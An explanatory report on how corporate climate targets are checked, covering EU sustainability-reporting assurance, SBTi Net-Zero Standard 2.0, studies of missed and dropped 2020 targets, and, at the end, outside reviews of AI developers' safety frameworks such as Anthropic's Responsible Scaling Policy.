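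The revised ESRS are meant to reduce this pressure. A company generally must not report information that isn't material, whereas EFRAG's draft made reporting it optional. The standards also clarify that "fair presentation" applies to the statement as a whole and not to each datapoint. The change could free assurers to spend more time on the figures that matter, such as emissions. It could also make a poor figure easier to excuse in an otherwise good report. It will take a few years of reports to see which happens.

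### Should the EU have kept the step to reasonable assurance?

The one reason lawmakers gave for removing the step to reasonable assurance was to avoid higher assurance costs. Costs would have risen, because practitioners would have had to do much more testing across a statement that covers everything from emissions to working conditions, much of it in text. The reporting standards have just changed, and there is no EU standard even for limited assurance. Extra testing also couldn't make a scope 3 estimate precise if the suppliers had never measured their emissions.

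But the original law already dealt with much of this. The Commission was to adopt the higher standard only after assessing whether it was feasible, and the EU dropped the standard without waiting for that assessment. The cost argument also fits awkwardly with the rest of the 2026 directive, which now requires only the largest companies to report, partly because they are "the most able to absorb the costs" of sustainability reporting.

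Companies are also about to save money on reporting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) cites EFRAG's estimate that its draft simplified standards would save companies about €3.7 billion between 2027 and 2031, or €4.7 billion including savings in their value chains. The Commission made further changes to the draft after that estimate. Still, some of the savings could have paid for better checks on the most important figures.

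The EU treated the choice between limited and reasonable assurance as one about the whole statement, which made reasonable assurance look more expensive than it needed to be. It could have required reasonable assurance only for scope 1 and 2 emissions and the base-year figure, and kept limited assurance for the rest. Most of these emissions come from fuel and electricity that are already metered and billed. For a company that advertises its progress, this would probably be worth the cost, because small errors in these figures can be large compared with the cut it reports.

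A company can presumably still choose to pay for the higher level, reasonable assurance. But the companies most likely to do so are those that expect to pass, and it would be most useful for the others.

### A different rule for advertising

Directive (EU) 2024/825, on empowering consumers for the green transition, covers what companies tell consumers. It treats advertising future environmental performance as misleading unless the company has a detailed and realistic plan for achieving it. The commitments must be public and verifiable, with measurable targets and deadlines. An independent expert must verify the plan regularly, and the findings must be available to consumers.

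Suppose a washing machine manufacturer prints "42% lower emissions by 2030" on the box but has no plan for meeting that target. The CSRD requires it to disclose that it has no plan, in a report that few of its customers will read. The advertising rule prohibits the claim until the manufacturer has a plan and an expert to verify it.

A clean CSRD conclusion probably wouldn't satisfy the advertising rule, which requires the plan to be realistic. The CSRD assurer checks whether the company has described its plan properly, so an unfunded plan could pass if the company admitted that it had no funding. That lack of funding should still make the plan fail under the advertising rule. Because the expert judges whether the plan is realistic, the work is closer to ISO validation, except that the expert has to come back. If the furnaces are two years late, the next verification should show it.

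Even this rule doesn't require the promise to be large. The rival could advertise "10% lower emissions by 2030", show the expert its contract for new boilers, and pass more easily than the manufacturer. Consumers could trust the claim but would have to work out for themselves that 10% isn't much. A company can also avoid the rule by not advertising its target, so some companies, including ones with good climate plans, may say less about their plans.

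Member states had until March 27, 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to *EU*, a notice from INC, the international trade body for nuts and dried fruit. The rules have applied only since September 27, 2026, so national authorities and courts have had almost no time to enforce them. How well the rules protect consumers will depend largely on how they interpret "realistic" and "regularly". An expert who checks the spending and emissions every year could expose a failing promise well before 2030, but one who reads the plan once every five years would offer little protection.

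## What became of corporate targets that ended in 2020

Most companies with SBTi-validated targets have not yet reached their target year, so nobody can say whether they kept their promises. The best evidence comes from an earlier group of corporate targets that ended in 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu, Nature Climate Change, 2025) examines what happened to them. The study covers corporate climate targets in general, and many of these probably never had SBTi validation, since the SBTi only began in 2015.

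### Met, missed and disappeared

The researchers started with companies that had told CDP, in an earlier year, about an emissions target ending in 2020. They then looked for any report of the outcome in 2020 or later. Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, a summary of the study's working paper, give the results for 1,041 companies:

| Outcome | Companies | Share |
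|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 61% |
| Failed | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared | 320 | 31% |

Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) defines a target as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting progress on it or moved the goal into the future. Its example is Finnair, which promised in 2017 to lower its emissions intensity by some 17% between 2013 and 2020. In 2020, the target was missing from the airline's financial statements. Finnair had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

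Only 88 (12%) of the 721 companies that reported an outcome had missed their targets. The 320 that reported no outcome probably did worse. The researchers estimated outcomes for 117 of these, all with targets for absolute emissions, and found that 63%, or about 74 companies, would have missed. That is nearly as many as the 88 that reported a miss.

If the same 63% applied to all 320, about 200 more companies would have missed their targets, and the failure rate for the whole sample would be about 28%. This is a rough guess, because the other 203 companies may have had different kinds of targets, such as intensity targets, which can be easier to meet.

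The same figures imply that about 43 of the 117 companies would have met their targets, so a target's disappearance doesn't prove that the company was hiding a failure. New managers may have replaced it with a more ambitious one, or the company may have stopped answering CDP's questionnaire.

The 633 successes also warrant some caution. The companies reported these outcomes themselves, so errors in their figures may hide some misses. The count doesn't reflect how much each company promised, so it would include the fictional rival with its 10% target. Many companies also emitted less in 2020 because they produced less during the pandemic shutdowns.

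### What happened after a miss

The 88 companies that missed their targets had at least reported an outcome, but most were less open in their own publications. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them. Only 26 of those companies acknowledged in their reports that they hadn't fully met their targets, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about the miss, while the researchers found 12 press releases from companies that had met their targets.

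Journalists covered three of the 88 companies that missed their targets, and all three had already acknowledged the miss in their reports. The researchers found 14 articles about the 633 companies that met their targets, and linked six of those articles to the companies' own press releases. They found no coverage of targets that had disappeared. Journalists seem to have had little interest in outcomes of any kind, and to have relied mostly on companies to announce them.

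The researchers also found no significant reaction in share prices or trading volumes, and no significant harm to the failed companies' environmental ratings, media sentiment or treatment in shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, a small effect would be hard to detect. Investors also can't react to news that never reached them, so the lack of a market reaction doesn't show that they would ignore a well-publicized miss.

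*Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a later paper by the same researchers, suggests another explanation. It identified 2,417 announcements of new targets and found that share prices tended to fall afterwards. The fall was larger for companies with more credible disclosures, and the companies whose shares reacted worst went on to cut their emissions more. Investors may have seen a credible target as a cost, in which case some shareholders might be relieved when a company gives up on one.

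According to Lu and colleagues, rating agencies tend to view new targets favorably. A company can therefore improve its rating by announcing a target and lose very little by missing it. NewClimate Institute cites the 2020 study to argue that the current system rewards ambition more than action.

### Why neither check covers a dropped target

Suppose the manufacturer emits 75,000 tonnes in 2029, when a straight-line path to its 2030 target of 58,000 tonnes would put it at 62,200. It then removes the 2030 target from its report and announces a 50% cut by 2035.

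The SBTi validated the old target years earlier by judging whether a 42% cut would be enough, and abandoning the target doesn't make that judgement wrong. The five-year review wouldn't have produced a finding on progress either. The accounting firm examines the 2029 figure and correctly concludes that the company emitted 75,000 tonnes. If the firm also assures the company's reported progress, it will be progress towards the 2035 target, because that is the one in the report. Everything the company publishes could be accurate without showing readers that it was 12,800 tonnes behind on its previous target.

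An attentive practitioner might notice that a target from last year's report is missing. If the criteria require the company to explain changes to its targets, an unexplained disappearance is an omission, but if they only require a description of current targets, there may be nothing to correct.

Someone other than the company has to keep a record of old targets and check them when they fall due. The SBTi's 2026 standard adds an assessment at the end of each target cycle. CDP's records made the study of 2020 targets possible, but the researchers' data agreement bars them from naming the companies whose targets disappeared. A CDP spokesperson told Columbia News Service that CDP had removed a limited search function that gave the public access to some company responses. A customer who wants to know whether a supplier dropped its 2020 target would have to find the supplier's old reports.

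Lu and colleagues propose that companies announce target outcomes on dates fixed in advance, as they do with earnings. Outsiders would then know when to expect a result and would notice if a company reported nothing that day. The researchers also want monitoring organizations to watch especially for targets that disappear.

Dropped targets also cause problems for researchers. If seven companies each cut emissions by 30% and three cut nothing, the average cut is 21%. If those three then leave the list, someone who studies only the remaining companies will find an average of 30%. This error is called survivorship bias. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) avoids it by reconstructing the history of the SBTi's dashboard, including the removals, from monthly Internet Archive copies from 2015 to 2024.

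### Do companies with validated targets cut more?

According to CDP Turkey's *Scaling urgent corporate climate action worldwide*, an older SBTi progress report found that a typical company with an approved target had cut its scope 1 and 2 emissions by 8.8% a year since setting it. That is more than twice the required 4.2%. But companies already cutting their emissions quickly have the most reason to apply, because they can expect to have their targets approved and to meet them.

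There is good evidence that this happens. *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance* (Sun, Jia and Oliva, 2025) cites earlier research in which many companies with validated targets already had better records than their peers, and a study which noted that many companies had met their targets within the year of approval. If the manufacturer ordered its electric furnaces in 2018 and had its target validated in 2020, the furnaces would cut its emissions with or without the SBTi.

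The better studies try to remove this effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Researchers match companies that adopt a validated target with similar ones that don't, and compare how much each group's emissions change:

estimated effect = change at adopters − change at matched non-adopters

If adopters cut emissions by 15% and the companies matched to them cut theirs by 10%, the estimated effect of the targets is 5 percentage points. This estimate is right only if adopters would also have cut emissions by 10% without their targets. Matching companies on size, industry and past emissions, for example, makes that more plausible. But researchers can't match on plans they can't see, such as an order for a new furnace.

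Sun and colleagues applied this method to more than 700 companies worldwide and found no significant effect overall. A small group of early adopters improved, but only four to five years after adoption. Most adopters had set their targets in 2020 or 2021, so the researchers considered it too early for a firm conclusion. *The role of science-based targets on carbon mitigation* (Li, Peng and Zhang, 2025) found significant reductions, but also only several years after adoption. The delay may reflect the time companies need to plan, fund and build new equipment. It could also mean that the earliest adopters were unusually committed, in which case later ones may never show the same improvement.

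Coqueret, Giroux and Qiu (2026) report a more favourable result in *The anatomy of decarbonizing firms*. Using data on more than 22,000 listed companies from 2014 to 2023, they estimate that adopting a science-based target reduces a company's emissions per unit of revenue by an additional 1.26% a year.

In the paper's unadjusted averages, companies with SBTi approval reduced their emissions footprint by about 4% a year, while the footprint of the average company in the full sample grew by 6%. That gap is ten percentage points, compared with an estimated effect of 1.26. The two numbers don't measure exactly the same thing, but most of the gap probably reflects which companies choose to set targets.

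An extra 1.26% a year is worth having but small compared with what the targets require. If the manufacturer's revenue stayed flat and its emissions would otherwise have stayed at 100,000 tonnes, the effect would cut them to about 93,900 tonnes after five years, whereas its straight-line path requires 79,000.

The results also differ by scope. Schüder and colleagues matched 3,113 listed companies in Europe, North America and Asia, and followed them for up to four years after they joined the SBTi. Participants' scope 1 emissions improved compared with those of similar companies. For scope 2, the result depended on how companies counted the emissions from their electricity. Participants improved under the market-based method, which uses the emissions of the power a company has contracted to buy, but the researchers found no effect under the location-based method, which uses the average emissions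 of the local grid.

One would expect this pattern if companies had signed contracts for renewable power without using less electricity. Such contracts may help finance new wind farms or may just assign existing clean power to a different customer. The company reports the same reduction either way, so the market-based figures alone can't show whether total emissions fell.

Schüder and colleagues found no effect on scope 3 emissions either, but this result is hard to interpret. In the data Coqueret and colleagues used, 96% of the scope 3 figures were estimates from models. Such estimates can miss real progress, so there is little good evidence about the largest part of most companies' emissions.

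Coqueret and colleagues describe a study by Florian Berg and colleagues, which found that the reductions among companies with approved targets came mainly from those that also had their emissions assured. Assurance might have helped these companies find and manage their emissions, or companies that were serious about cutting emissions might have been more willing to pay for assurance. Berg leans at least partly towards the second explanation. He told MIT Sloan, where he works, that hiring an outside assurer is one sign of serious intent.

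Long-term net-zero pledges, with or without SBTi validation, seem to have a similarly modest effect. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) used a matched difference-in-differences design and found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts after companies adopted such pledges, though their estimates were consistent with gradual cuts. They also found some improvements in how companies managed climate issues, but these often began before the formal pledge, which suggests that some companies announced a change already under way.

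The SBTi is more confident about the effect of validated targets. Its publication *The impact of setting science-based targets on businesses* cites several studies, including the one by Li and colleagues, as evidence that companies with validated targets cut emissions more than their peers. It also reports that 86% of surveyed companies saw a positive effect on their pace of decarbonization. According to ESG Dive, the survey covered 171 companies that had held a validated target for more than two years. These companies don't know what they would have emitted without a target, and the survey didn't include companies that had given up on theirs.

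Companies that get a target validated probably cut the emissions they control directly a little faster than similar companies without one, but only after some years. How much of that is due to the validation is uncertain, because no study can match companies on how much they already wanted to cut.

### How many companies are on track

The SBTi's most recent yearly figures measure adoption of targets. *Corporate climate target-setting up 40% in 2025* (SBTi, 2026) counts 9,764 companies with validated targets at the end of 2025, 40% more than a year earlier. A company is counted once its targets are validated, whatever happens to its emissions afterwards.

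Other published figures on progress differ considerably. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that the Conference Board, a business research group, classes many corporate climate targets as at risk, including those of about 58% of S&P 500 companies with scope 1 targets. The consultancy PwC reports that more companies were on track for their scope 1 and 2 targets than in earlier years. Trellis reports that Accenture, another consultancy, found that only 16% of the world's 4,000 largest companies by revenue were on track for net zero in scopes 1 and 2 by 2050.

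Accenture and PwC disagree partly because they define "on track" differently. Accenture measured every company against net zero, whether or not the company had promised it, while PwC measured companies against their own targets. A company could therefore be on track by PwC's test and far behind by Accenture's. Counting companies can also overstate progress, because the 16% that passed Accenture's test produced only 4% of the group's emissions.

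None of the three figures is limited to companies with SBTi-validated targets, or to companies with assured emissions data. Companies often understate their emissions when nobody outside has checked them, according to research by Berg and colleagues that Coqueret and colleagues cite. If the understatement grows over time, or begins only after the base year, some companies will appear to be on track when they aren't.

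Dropped targets can distort these figures too. Suppose 100 companies have targets and 60 are on track. If 20 of the 40 that are behind abandon their targets, the share on track rises from 60% to 75%, even though no company has cut its emissions further. To prevent this, whoever publishes the figure has to keep the 20 companies in the count and report them as having dropped their targets.

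## The SBTi's 2026 standard joins validation to assured progress

Under the SBTi's first-generation rules, a company can miss a validated target without anyone formally determining that it did. The SBTi has tried to fix this in Version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which it published on June 11, 2026. Companies can submit targets under the new rules from February 1, 2027. When a target ends, they must report the result, and larger companies must hire an independent firm to assure the figures for the target's first and last years.

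The SBTi calls this arrangement its Assurance Model. It replaces the mandatory five-year review, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

### Which companies need assurance

The criteria published by the SBTi (2026) divide companies into two categories:

| Where the parent company is incorporated | The company is in Category A if it has |
|---|---|
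| Any country | Turnover of at least €450 million, or at least 1,000 full-time staff |
| A high-income country | Either of the above, or scope 1 and 2 emissions of at least 10,000 tonnes, or two of these: a €25 million balance sheet, €50 million in turnover, 250 full-time staff |

All other companies are in Category B. The thresholds apply to the whole corporate group, and a company keeps its category for the full cycle. The fictional manufacturer is in Category A wherever its parent is based, because it has more than 1,000 employees.

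Category B companies don't need assurance for their base-year data or their progress. They don't have to set scope 3 targets, and most don't have to publish their transition plans. They still need board approval, scope 1 and 2 targets, annual reports and an assessment at the end of the cycle.

The SBTi explains its choices in its *Basis for Conclusions Report* (2026). Most respondents to its consultations agreed that assurance was important, but many worried about the cost and about access to qualified auditors, especially for smaller companies.

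This is a good reason to spare a small firm, but a company's emissions affect its category only in high-income countries. A cement maker in a lower-income country with 900 employees and €400 million in turnover would be in Category B even if it emitted two million tonnes a year.

### One company through a five-year cycle

Suppose the manufacturer has never had a target and emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2026, all in scope 1. Before it submits a target, its board must approve it and accept overall accountability for it. In *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*, the law firm Slaughter and May describes this as a new layer of accountability for boards.

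The SBTi's first draft would have required a company to pledge publicly to reach net zero before the SBTi validated anything. In the second consultation, 86% of respondents supported public disclosure of a net-zero ambition, but the SBTi dropped the idea after lawyers warned that companies that pledged without a plan could face greenwashing claims.

The company must use the most recent year with comprehensive data as its base year, unless that year is unrepresentative. This removes most of the freedom that first-time applicants have under Version 1 to choose their base year.

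Criterion C7 makes the biggest change for accuracy. It requires an accredited independent firm to give at least limited assurance on the base-year figures for all three scopes and on any other metric behind the target. The company must publish what the assurance covered and a summary of the findings. An overstated base-year figure could easily pass under Version 1, but the assurer now has to look for one. For scope 3, the assurer may be able to do little more than confirm that the company applied its estimation method properly.

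The company then submits its target for Target Validation. A validation body that the SBTi recognizes checks the target against the SBTi's criteria. It also checks that the company has a transition plan with the required elements, but it doesn't judge whether the plan is any good. A plan that relies on cheap hydrogen could pass if the company lists hydrogen as a dependency and describes how it will address that dependency. The company has 15 months after validation to publish its plan, and the SBTi (2026) expects that publication will let others judge the plan's quality.

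Each year after that, under criterion C36, the company reports its scope 1 and 2 emissions, its progress on each target, its actions and the obstacles it faces. It must disclose whether anyone assured the figures, but assurance is optional in these years. The SBTi consulted on mandatory mid-term targets, which civil society groups saw as useful checkpoints, but many industry respondents objected to the extra administration. The second draft also explored spot checks. The final model has only two assessments, at the start and the end, so a company can fall behind for years before an outsider has to check its progress.

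At the end of the cycle, under criterion C37, the manufacturer compiles a full inventory for the target year, calculates the change in each scope and compares the result with each target. An independent firm gives at least limited assurance on the data and calculations. The validation body then carries out the End-of-cycle Assessment to check whether all this meets the criteria.

### How precise the assured result will be

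Errors matter more in a five-year target because the period is short. Suppose the manufacturer must cut its emissions in a straight line from 100,000 tonnes in 2026 to 10,000 in 2050, ignoring any minimum yearly rate. Its emissions must then fall by 3,750 tonnes a year. That brings them to 85,000 tonnes in 2030, a 15% cut.

With a materiality threshold of 5% of total emissions, the true figures could be 95,000 tonnes in 2026 and 89,250 in 2030 in the worst case, a cut of only about 6%. C37 gives the assurer a reason to be stricter, because the assurance has to cover the progress calculation as well as the tonnages. But neither C7 nor C37 sets a threshold, so the strictness of the check depends largely on the assurance firm.

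The rule for correcting old figures is also loose. At the end of the cycle, the company must consider whether it has found errors in its base-year data, but it has to recalculate only if they change a scope's total by 5% or more. If the manufacturer discovers that it emitted 96,000 tonnes in 2026, not 100,000, the 4% error doesn't trigger a recalculation. It could reach 85,000 tonnes and report a 15% cut while knowing that the real cut was 11.5%, though a careful assurer might object.

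### When the first cycle can end

A near-term target covers five years from the start of the company's most recent reporting period at the time it submits the target. If this means the last completed period, the first full cycles will end in 2030. A company that reports from April to March and submits in February 2027 would start its cycle in April 2025 and finish in March 2030. The manufacturer reports by calendar year, so its cycle would run from January 2026 to December 2030. (On this reading, the base year is also the first year of the cycle, so a "five-year" target includes only four years of cuts.)

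The manufacturer then has until the end of 2031 to complete its End-of-cycle Assessment. The result may take another six months to appear on the SBTi's dashboard, so the public might not see it until mid-2032.

Some results should come sooner, because a company can choose a shorter first cycle to fit its business or reporting cycle, and the criterion sets no minimum length. A three-year cycle, for example, could end in December 2028.

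Many companies that already have validated targets will wait much longer. The SBTi advises companies with 2030 targets to keep them under Version 1 and, from 2028, to set targets for 2030 to 2035. If they follow this advice, their first mandatory End-of-cycle Assessment will be for a cycle that ends in 2035. The SBTi plans to make progress assessment available to Version 1 users before then, but companies that expect a bad result have little reason to volunteer.

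### Does the SBTi now verify progress?

*The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026), a review of the new standard published by NewClimate Institute in June, describes the SBTi as expanding its role from validating targets to "verifying companies' progress in meeting them over time". But according to the SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026), neither the SBTi nor any validation body it recognizes "independently verifies the emissions data or other information provided by companies".

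These statements seem to contradict each other, but they use "verify" in different senses. The work divides like this:

| Question | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: is the target enough? | The validation body checks it against the SBTi's criteria | The same |
| Accuracy: are the figures right? | An assurer gives limited assurance on the first and last years | No outside check required |
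| Adherence: did the company meet its target? | The company calculates the result, the assurer checks the calculation, and the validation body checks the submission against the criteria | The company calculates the result, and the validation body checks the submission against the criteria |

NewClimate is right in the everyday sense. Under Version 2.0, a company that promised a 15% cut and achieved 5% must submit both numbers to the validation body.

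The SBTi is right in the technical sense of verification, because the validation body accepts the company's figures without checking them. If the manufacturer left the gas boilers at one of its plants out of those figures, the assurer might find the omission, but the validation body has no duty to look for it. If a Category B company chooses not to pay for assurance, nobody has that duty, so NewClimate's description fits these companies worst.

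The SBTi called the final step a "Performance Assessment" in its drafts, but changed the name to avoid overstating what the validation body does. It also replaced "performance" with "progress" throughout the standard, partly because "performance" can imply a definitive judgement on whether a company achieved its goal. The lawyers who reviewed the draft were among those who raised this concern.

The new names are more accurate, but they also show how limited the step is. The company itself will make the main statement on whether it met its target, though in Category A an assurer will have checked the arithmetic. A customer who sees that a company "completed its End-of-cycle Assessment" could easily think it met its targets, when it may have missed every one. Whether customers are misled will depend largely on how clearly the dashboard shows the result, and the criteria require only that companies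 agree to the display of "relevant information".

### What happens after a miss

Suppose the manufacturer emits 95,000 tonnes in 2030 instead of 85,000, achieving a third of the cut it promised. Under the SBTi's "best efforts" principle, this shortfall alone doesn't remove the company from the system. According to the SBTi's FAQ on its *Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0* (2026), a company can stay if it uses every means it has to cut emissions, is open about what kept it from meeting the target and explains how it will respond. The principle already applies to targets set under Version 1, according to the same FAQ.

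The manufacturer must publish the barriers to its progress. If it says the grid connection for its electric furnaces came late, this doesn't improve its reported progress, though it may affect how the company describes the result. The explanation also gets less checking than the rest of the report, because the required assurance covers data and calculations, and the validation body doesn't independently verify what companies tell it. An assurer reviewing the furnace project's records might notice that the company ordered the connection two years late, but C37 doesn't specifically require anyone to check.

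The SBTi also recommends that companies buy carbon removals if they miss a target, but these can't count towards the target. The standard's first draft required companies that fell short in scope 1 to buy removals. Few respondents supported this, and most preferred a tougher target in the next cycle.

The next target does get tougher, at least in tonnes. Suppose the end point stays at 10,000 tonnes in 2050:

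| | Met its 2030 target | Missed its 2030 target |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2030 | 85,000 tonnes | 95,000 tonnes |
| Required cut per year from 2030 | 3,750 tonnes | 4,250 tonnes |
| Target for 2035 | 66,250 tonnes | 73,750 tonnes |
| Cut from 2030 to 2035 | 22.1% | 22.4% |

The company that missed its target must cut 500 tonnes more each year. But each cycle has a new base year, so both companies would announce a new target of about 22%, and a reader who saw only the new targets couldn't tell which company had met its old one.

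The company that missed also never makes up for its extra emissions. Even if it follows its new line until 2050, it emits 120,000 tonnes more in total than if it had followed the original line from 2026. That is more than a year of emissions at its starting level.

The SBTi considered a method that would have dealt with this. Under "Budget Conserving Contraction", a company's past emissions would have affected its next target, so that its total stayed within a fixed carbon budget. In the first consultation, 47% of respondents preferred the simpler straight line and 31% preferred the budget method, which many considered too complex. The SBTi also found that recent base years made the difference between the methods much smaller. That argument is convincing for a company's first target, because a recent base year leaves little history to correct. It is probably less convincing for a company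 that misses several targets in a row. The budget idea remains only as part of an optional method for scope 1.

There are good reasons to let a company keep its SBTi status after a missed target if it publishes the result. Nearly a third of the corporate targets that ended in 2020 disappeared, and a company that expects to lose its status after a miss has more reason to leave before the assessment. Letting it stay could produce more honest reports. The manufacturer also can't build the power line to its own factory. But if every miss is acceptable with an explanation, a target becomes little more than a forecast, and the companies that worked hardest to meet theirs get little credit.

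The balance depends on the minimum progress criteria that the SBTi intends to set for companies that want to validate new targets after their first cycle. It plans to publish the criteria in an Assurance Manual, and the *Basis for Conclusions Report* says the detailed assurance documents will be available before the standard takes effect in February 2027. In October 2026, the online edition of the standard still described the criteria as something the SBTi "intends to introduce", and the manual doesn't seem to have been published. Companies therefore know that there will be a minimum, but not whether the manufacturer's one third would meet it.

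The SBTi has already struggled to set a numerical benchmark for progress. Version 2.0 includes an optional programme that recognizes companies for funding climate action beyond their own value chains. To qualify under the second draft, companies that had already been assessed had to have achieved 90% of all their validated targets. The final version requires "substantial progress" instead, because the SBTi concluded that one benchmark was difficult to apply to so many types of targets and actions. The minimum progress criteria will face the same difficulty, and they matter much more because they will decide which companies can stay with the SBTi.

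The manual will also have to deal with early renewals. The SBTi lets a company submit its next target up to 24 months before the current one ends, to avoid gaps between targets. The manufacturer could therefore get its next target approved in 2029, before anyone has assessed the first one. It would need assured figures for its new base year, probably 2028, and the SBTi could use them to test its progress up to that point. Without such a test, a company far behind on its target would have a reason to renew early.

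### Does more choice weaken the check on adequacy?

Version 2.0 offers companies many more ways to set a target:

| Scope | Ways to set a near-term target |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cut total emissions in a straight line, cut emissions per unit along a sector pathway, or follow the company's own schedule for replacing equipment |
| 2 | Raise the share of low-carbon electricity, or cut total emissions |
| 3 | Cut total emissions, raise the share of direct suppliers or customers that are moving towards net zero, or set separate targets for categories or activities such as steel |

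Hans and Mooldijk think that this flexibility could make it hard to distinguish ambitious targets from those that just meet the minimum. NewClimate Institute (2025) had already warned in its response to the second draft that similar companies might set very different scope 3 targets. According to the review, this could repeat a problem with Version 1, under which the ultra-fast fashion company Shein received the same 1.5°C validation as H&M even though NewClimate considers Shein's strategy much weaker.

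Suppose two furniture makers each have 150,000 tonnes of scope 3 emissions. One sets a target to cut them by 15%. The other sets a target to raise the share of its spending that goes to suppliers "in transition" from 20% to 45%. If both targets meet the SBTi's benchmarks, both companies pass validation. Five years later, both have assured figures showing that they met their targets. The first has 127,500 tonnes of scope 3 emissions. The second may have more than 150,000, because it bought more furniture parts or because its suppliers set targets and then missed them. Its assurer confirmed that it counted its suppliers correctly, but that count gives very little information about its emissions.

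Hans and Mooldijk know of little evidence on whether supplier and customer targets work, and neither they nor the SBTi cites a study that settles the question. These targets may be useful, but the SBTi treats them as equivalent to a cut in emissions without showing that they are.

In other respects, the check on adequacy has become stricter. The old 40% threshold is gone, so every Category A company now needs a scope 3 target. The target must cover each category that accounts for at least 5% of scope 3 emissions, apart from some permitted exclusions. This rule replaces the requirement to cover two-thirds of scope 3 emissions, and the SBTi estimates that it would cover more than 90% of them on average. The SBTi also removed a scope 3 method based on reducing emissions intensity by 7% a year, because no scientific pathway supported it.

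One of the new exceptions could be large. If a company shows that it can't reasonably apply any of the options to the emissions from using its products, it may address the same amount of emissions elsewhere, or request permission to go without a near-term target for its product-use emissions. It would still need a long-term target and a plan with milestones. For a company that makes gas boilers, product use could account for nearly all emissions, so the effect of the exception depends heavily on how strictly the SBTi handles these requests.

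The SBTi offers companies more choice mainly because they have different ways of cutting emissions. This argument is most convincing for scope 1. A steelmaker may replace a furnace once in several decades, so its emissions will stay flat for years and then drop sharply. Measured against a straight line, it would seem to be failing before the replacement and doing very well afterwards. Hans and Mooldijk accept this point. In their comparison of Version 2.0 with good practice, adapted from an overview by Net Zero Tracker, they recommend plans that follow each sector's technology instead of a straight line. They would narrow the choice by sector, for example by requiring carmakers to set targets for their sales of zero-emission vehicles. The SBTi is now updating its sector standards and could still add such requirements.

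The scope 3 options came from the consultations. The first draft made supplier targets compulsory, which respondents considered infeasible. The second relied on targets for the share of suppliers, purchases or products that met a benchmark, but companies pointed out that these gave no credit for using less material. The SBTi then brought back targets for total emissions and kept most of the others. Each step was reasonable, but together they left companies with many options.

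Industry sent 75% of the survey responses in both consultations, while civil society sent 10% in the first and 8% in the second. Companies know best what they can carry out, but they also benefit from an easier option, so a majority in these surveys is better evidence that a rule is practical than that it is strict enough.

NewClimate worries that the SBTi could end up mainly encouraging as many companies as possible to take part, instead of identifying the leaders. That might still be worthwhile, because modest targets at thousands of companies could cut emissions more than strict ones at a few hundred. But customers and investors would have to stop treating validation as a sign that a company is doing especially well.

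Stronger assurance can't make up for a weak target, but it may help to expose one. At the end of the cycle, a company must report the change in its emissions for each scope, whatever kind of target it chose. The second furniture maker would have to report this change alongside its success with suppliers. A company can use certificates and similar instruments to support its targets, but it can claim an emissions reduction only if its physical inventory changes. For electricity, this means the location-based figure. This rule should make it easier to spot companies that bought renewable power certificates without reducing their own consumption. The SBTi has not yet settled how projects outside the physical inventory will count towards a target, and it plans a pilot test.

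By the early 2030s, the SBTi should hold assured emissions data from companies with every kind of target, and could test which kinds were associated with real cuts. The comparison would be useful only if it included companies that left before their assessment, and neither C36 nor C37 covers what the dashboard should show about them.

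## Outside reviews of AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers write their own safety frameworks, much as companies write their own climate targets, and outsiders have begun to review them. Some laws now require audits, but most reviews so far are voluntary. Researchers and campaign groups grade the published frameworks, and a few specialist organizations get internal access to examine the developers' claims about risk.

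Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was the first company to publish a safety framework, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Anthropic revised this framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic would cross it if AI compressed two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one:

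speed-up = current yearly progress in AI capabilities ÷ yearly progress in 2018–2024

The threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

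For this threshold, adequacy is whether those safeguards, introduced at that point, would keep the risk acceptably low. Accuracy is whether Anthropic's statement about its speed-up is right, and adherence is whether it had the safeguards in place on time. The voluntary reviews divide roughly like this:

| Type of review | What it mainly tests | Evidence | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading of published frameworks | Adequacy | Public documents, sometimes a company survey | The grader publishes a low grade |
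| Review of a company's risk report | Accuracy | The report, sometimes with internal data and interviews | The reviewer publishes its disagreement, if the terms allow |
| Embedded evaluation | Accuracy, and adherence if the terms cover it | Internal systems and staff, within agreed limits | The evaluator publishes, usually after the company has made redactions |
| Compliance review (mostly a proposal) | Adherence | The framework and internal records | Depends on the design |

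In practice, a bad result mainly brings bad publicity. The company still decides whether to change anything.

### Grading the published text

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung made an early attempt to judge frameworks systematically. Their rubric grades frameworks from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") on each of seven criteria, which 21 indicators make concrete. They argued that companies shouldn't decide whether their own frameworks are adequate, and that governments should ultimately do so, with input from academics and civil society.

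They also suggested a formula for combining the results:

total = (weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

Multiplying scores penalizes a framework that is very weak in one respect. If one framework scores 4, 4 and 1 and another scores 3, 3 and 3, both add up to 9, but their products are 16 and 27. Weights have no effect on the ranking, because doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles both products, to 32 and 54. Making effectiveness count for more would require raising its score to a power or going back to adding.

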